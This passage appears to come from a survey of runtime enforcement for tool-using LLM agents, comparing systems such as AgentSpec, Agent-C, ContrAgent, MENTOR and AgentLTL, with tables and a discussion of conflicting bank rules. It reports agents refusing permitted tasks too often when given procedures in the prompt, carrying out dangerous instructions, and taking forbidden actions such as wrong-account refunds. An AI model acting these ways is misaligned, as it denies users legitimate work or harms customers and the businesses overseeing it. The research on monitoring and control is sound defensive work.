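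Software between the agent and its tools can enforce this. It records every call and its result, and checks each new call before the tool runs. For this rule, it only needs to track whether verification has succeeded. If the agent tries to open the account before then, the software blocks the call and returns an explanation. The same kind of automaton tracked the delivery robot's parcel, but here it filters actions instead of helping to plan them.

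Some rules can't be broken before the session ends. For example, if the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, it can still send one at any time until then, so the software checks for missing confirmations at the end.

Some rules depend on names and amounts. For example, verifying one customer's identity shouldn't give access to another customer's account. Ordinary atomic propositions can't cover every possible customer, so these systems add variables and compare their values.

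Many useful rules need no memory. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates rules that depend on the current call from those that depend on earlier data, elapsed time, or the meaning of free text. In the recorded runs it examined, five of its obligations needed only the current call.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), an early system of this kind, also works mostly on the current step. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories without the rules, and none with them. Its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules.

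### Compliance and completed tasks

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put order at the centre. Their system, Agent-C, combines the rules, the history and the proposed call into one logical formula. A solver then determines whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call. The researchers tested it on simulated customer service, and counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules:

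| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |

Blocking can raise the completion figures because an agent that would have broken a rule gets another chance. The 100% figure follows from the design, and the guarantee covers only the formal rules, not the policy document they are based on. In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer asked for something the policy forbids, such as a refund to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

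Telling an agent the rules is less effective than enforcing them. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compared both approaches in seven customer-service settings, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. ContrAgent is their own system, which compiles rules into automata:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
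| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent with the procedure in its prompt refused too often, especially when there were many rules. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were few rules but 18% when there were ten or more, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% however many rules there were.

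A blocked agent may try the same call again. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also suggests a call that would make progress, such as checking the distance before booking a trip. With these suggestions and the rest of the system in place, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five attempts rose from 21% to 40% for retail and from 34% to 61% for airlines. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 23% to 26% for retail and from 55% to 64% for airlines.

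MENTOR uses language models to translate a written manual into formulas and to test the formulas on examples. Anand and colleagues say that passing these tests doesn't prove that the translation is correct. Their system also checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false.

### When two rules conflict

A bank might require its agent to verify a caller's identity before changing anything on an account, and to freeze a card before the end of any call that reports it stolen. A caller whose bag has been stolen may have no way to prove who they are. The agent must then either freeze the card without verification or leave a thief with a working card. A planner with weighted norms would compare the weights of the two violations and would probably freeze the card.

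Agent-C would reject the freeze because Agent-C requires every rule to hold. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives the agent an error message. If the agent then ends the session, Agent-C records that the session may have broken a rule. MENTOR would also prevent the agent from finishing while the card was still active, until the agent reached a limit on calls. AgentSpec applies the response of every rule whose conditions hold and does not rank the rules.

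ContrAgent looks for conflicts in advance by testing whether all the rules can hold together, and reports the smallest sets that can't. This would catch "always freeze the card" alongside "never freeze a card". It would miss the bank's problem, because the bank's two rules both hold whenever the caller can prove their identity. At run time, a rule can make ContrAgent block an action, replace it with a safer one or pass the decision to a person. The last option would be the sensible choice for the bank.

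Two other proposals settle conflicts by rank. *SARC* (2026) requires designers to set precedence rules before deployment or to send conflicts to a person. It doesn't let language models negotiate a solution, because nobody could audit the result. Its hard constraints all apply at once. When soft constraints overlap, only the largest penalty applies, so that one regulation cited by several agents isn't counted several times. *Springdrift* (2026) has an experimental component that compares norms by priority level and lists the rules behind each verdict. Either approach could rank stopping a theft above verifying identity, but only if the designer had thought of such a case.

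Without weights, a minor lapse can also count as much as a serious one. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 against 37 rules. Depending on the setting, the agent achieved the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, but it never did so without breaking at least one rule, so it scored 0% for reliable compliance. In 97% to 99% of the successful runs, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. It would also have scored 0% if it had been leaking customers' data instead.

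### Temporal rules with weights

The closest relative of weighted norms is Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, who give each temporal rule a weight and score a run by

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

If one rule has weight 3 and another has weight 1, breaking only the lighter one gives a score of 0.75. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's cost, this score is the same whether the agent breaks the rule once or ten times.

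Elkoussy and Perez used this score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on artificial tasks that required calling tools in a set order. The reward was a weighted sum in which compliance with the temporal formulas counted for half, a correct answer for a quarter, and similarity to a reference run for a quarter. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and average compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. Because the reward also included the other two parts, the improvement can't be attributed to the temporal rules alone.

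They also tried enforcing the rules on seven untrained models. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting it through if the agent insisted, raised compliance for five of them. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst option for four, because those agents lost the chance to recover. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 when violations could end the run.

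A model trained on this score could learn to break a low-weight rule to keep a high-weight one, which a system that only blocks actions can't do. However, the tests never required such a choice, because Elkoussy and Perez derived each task's rules from a reference run that satisfies all of them.
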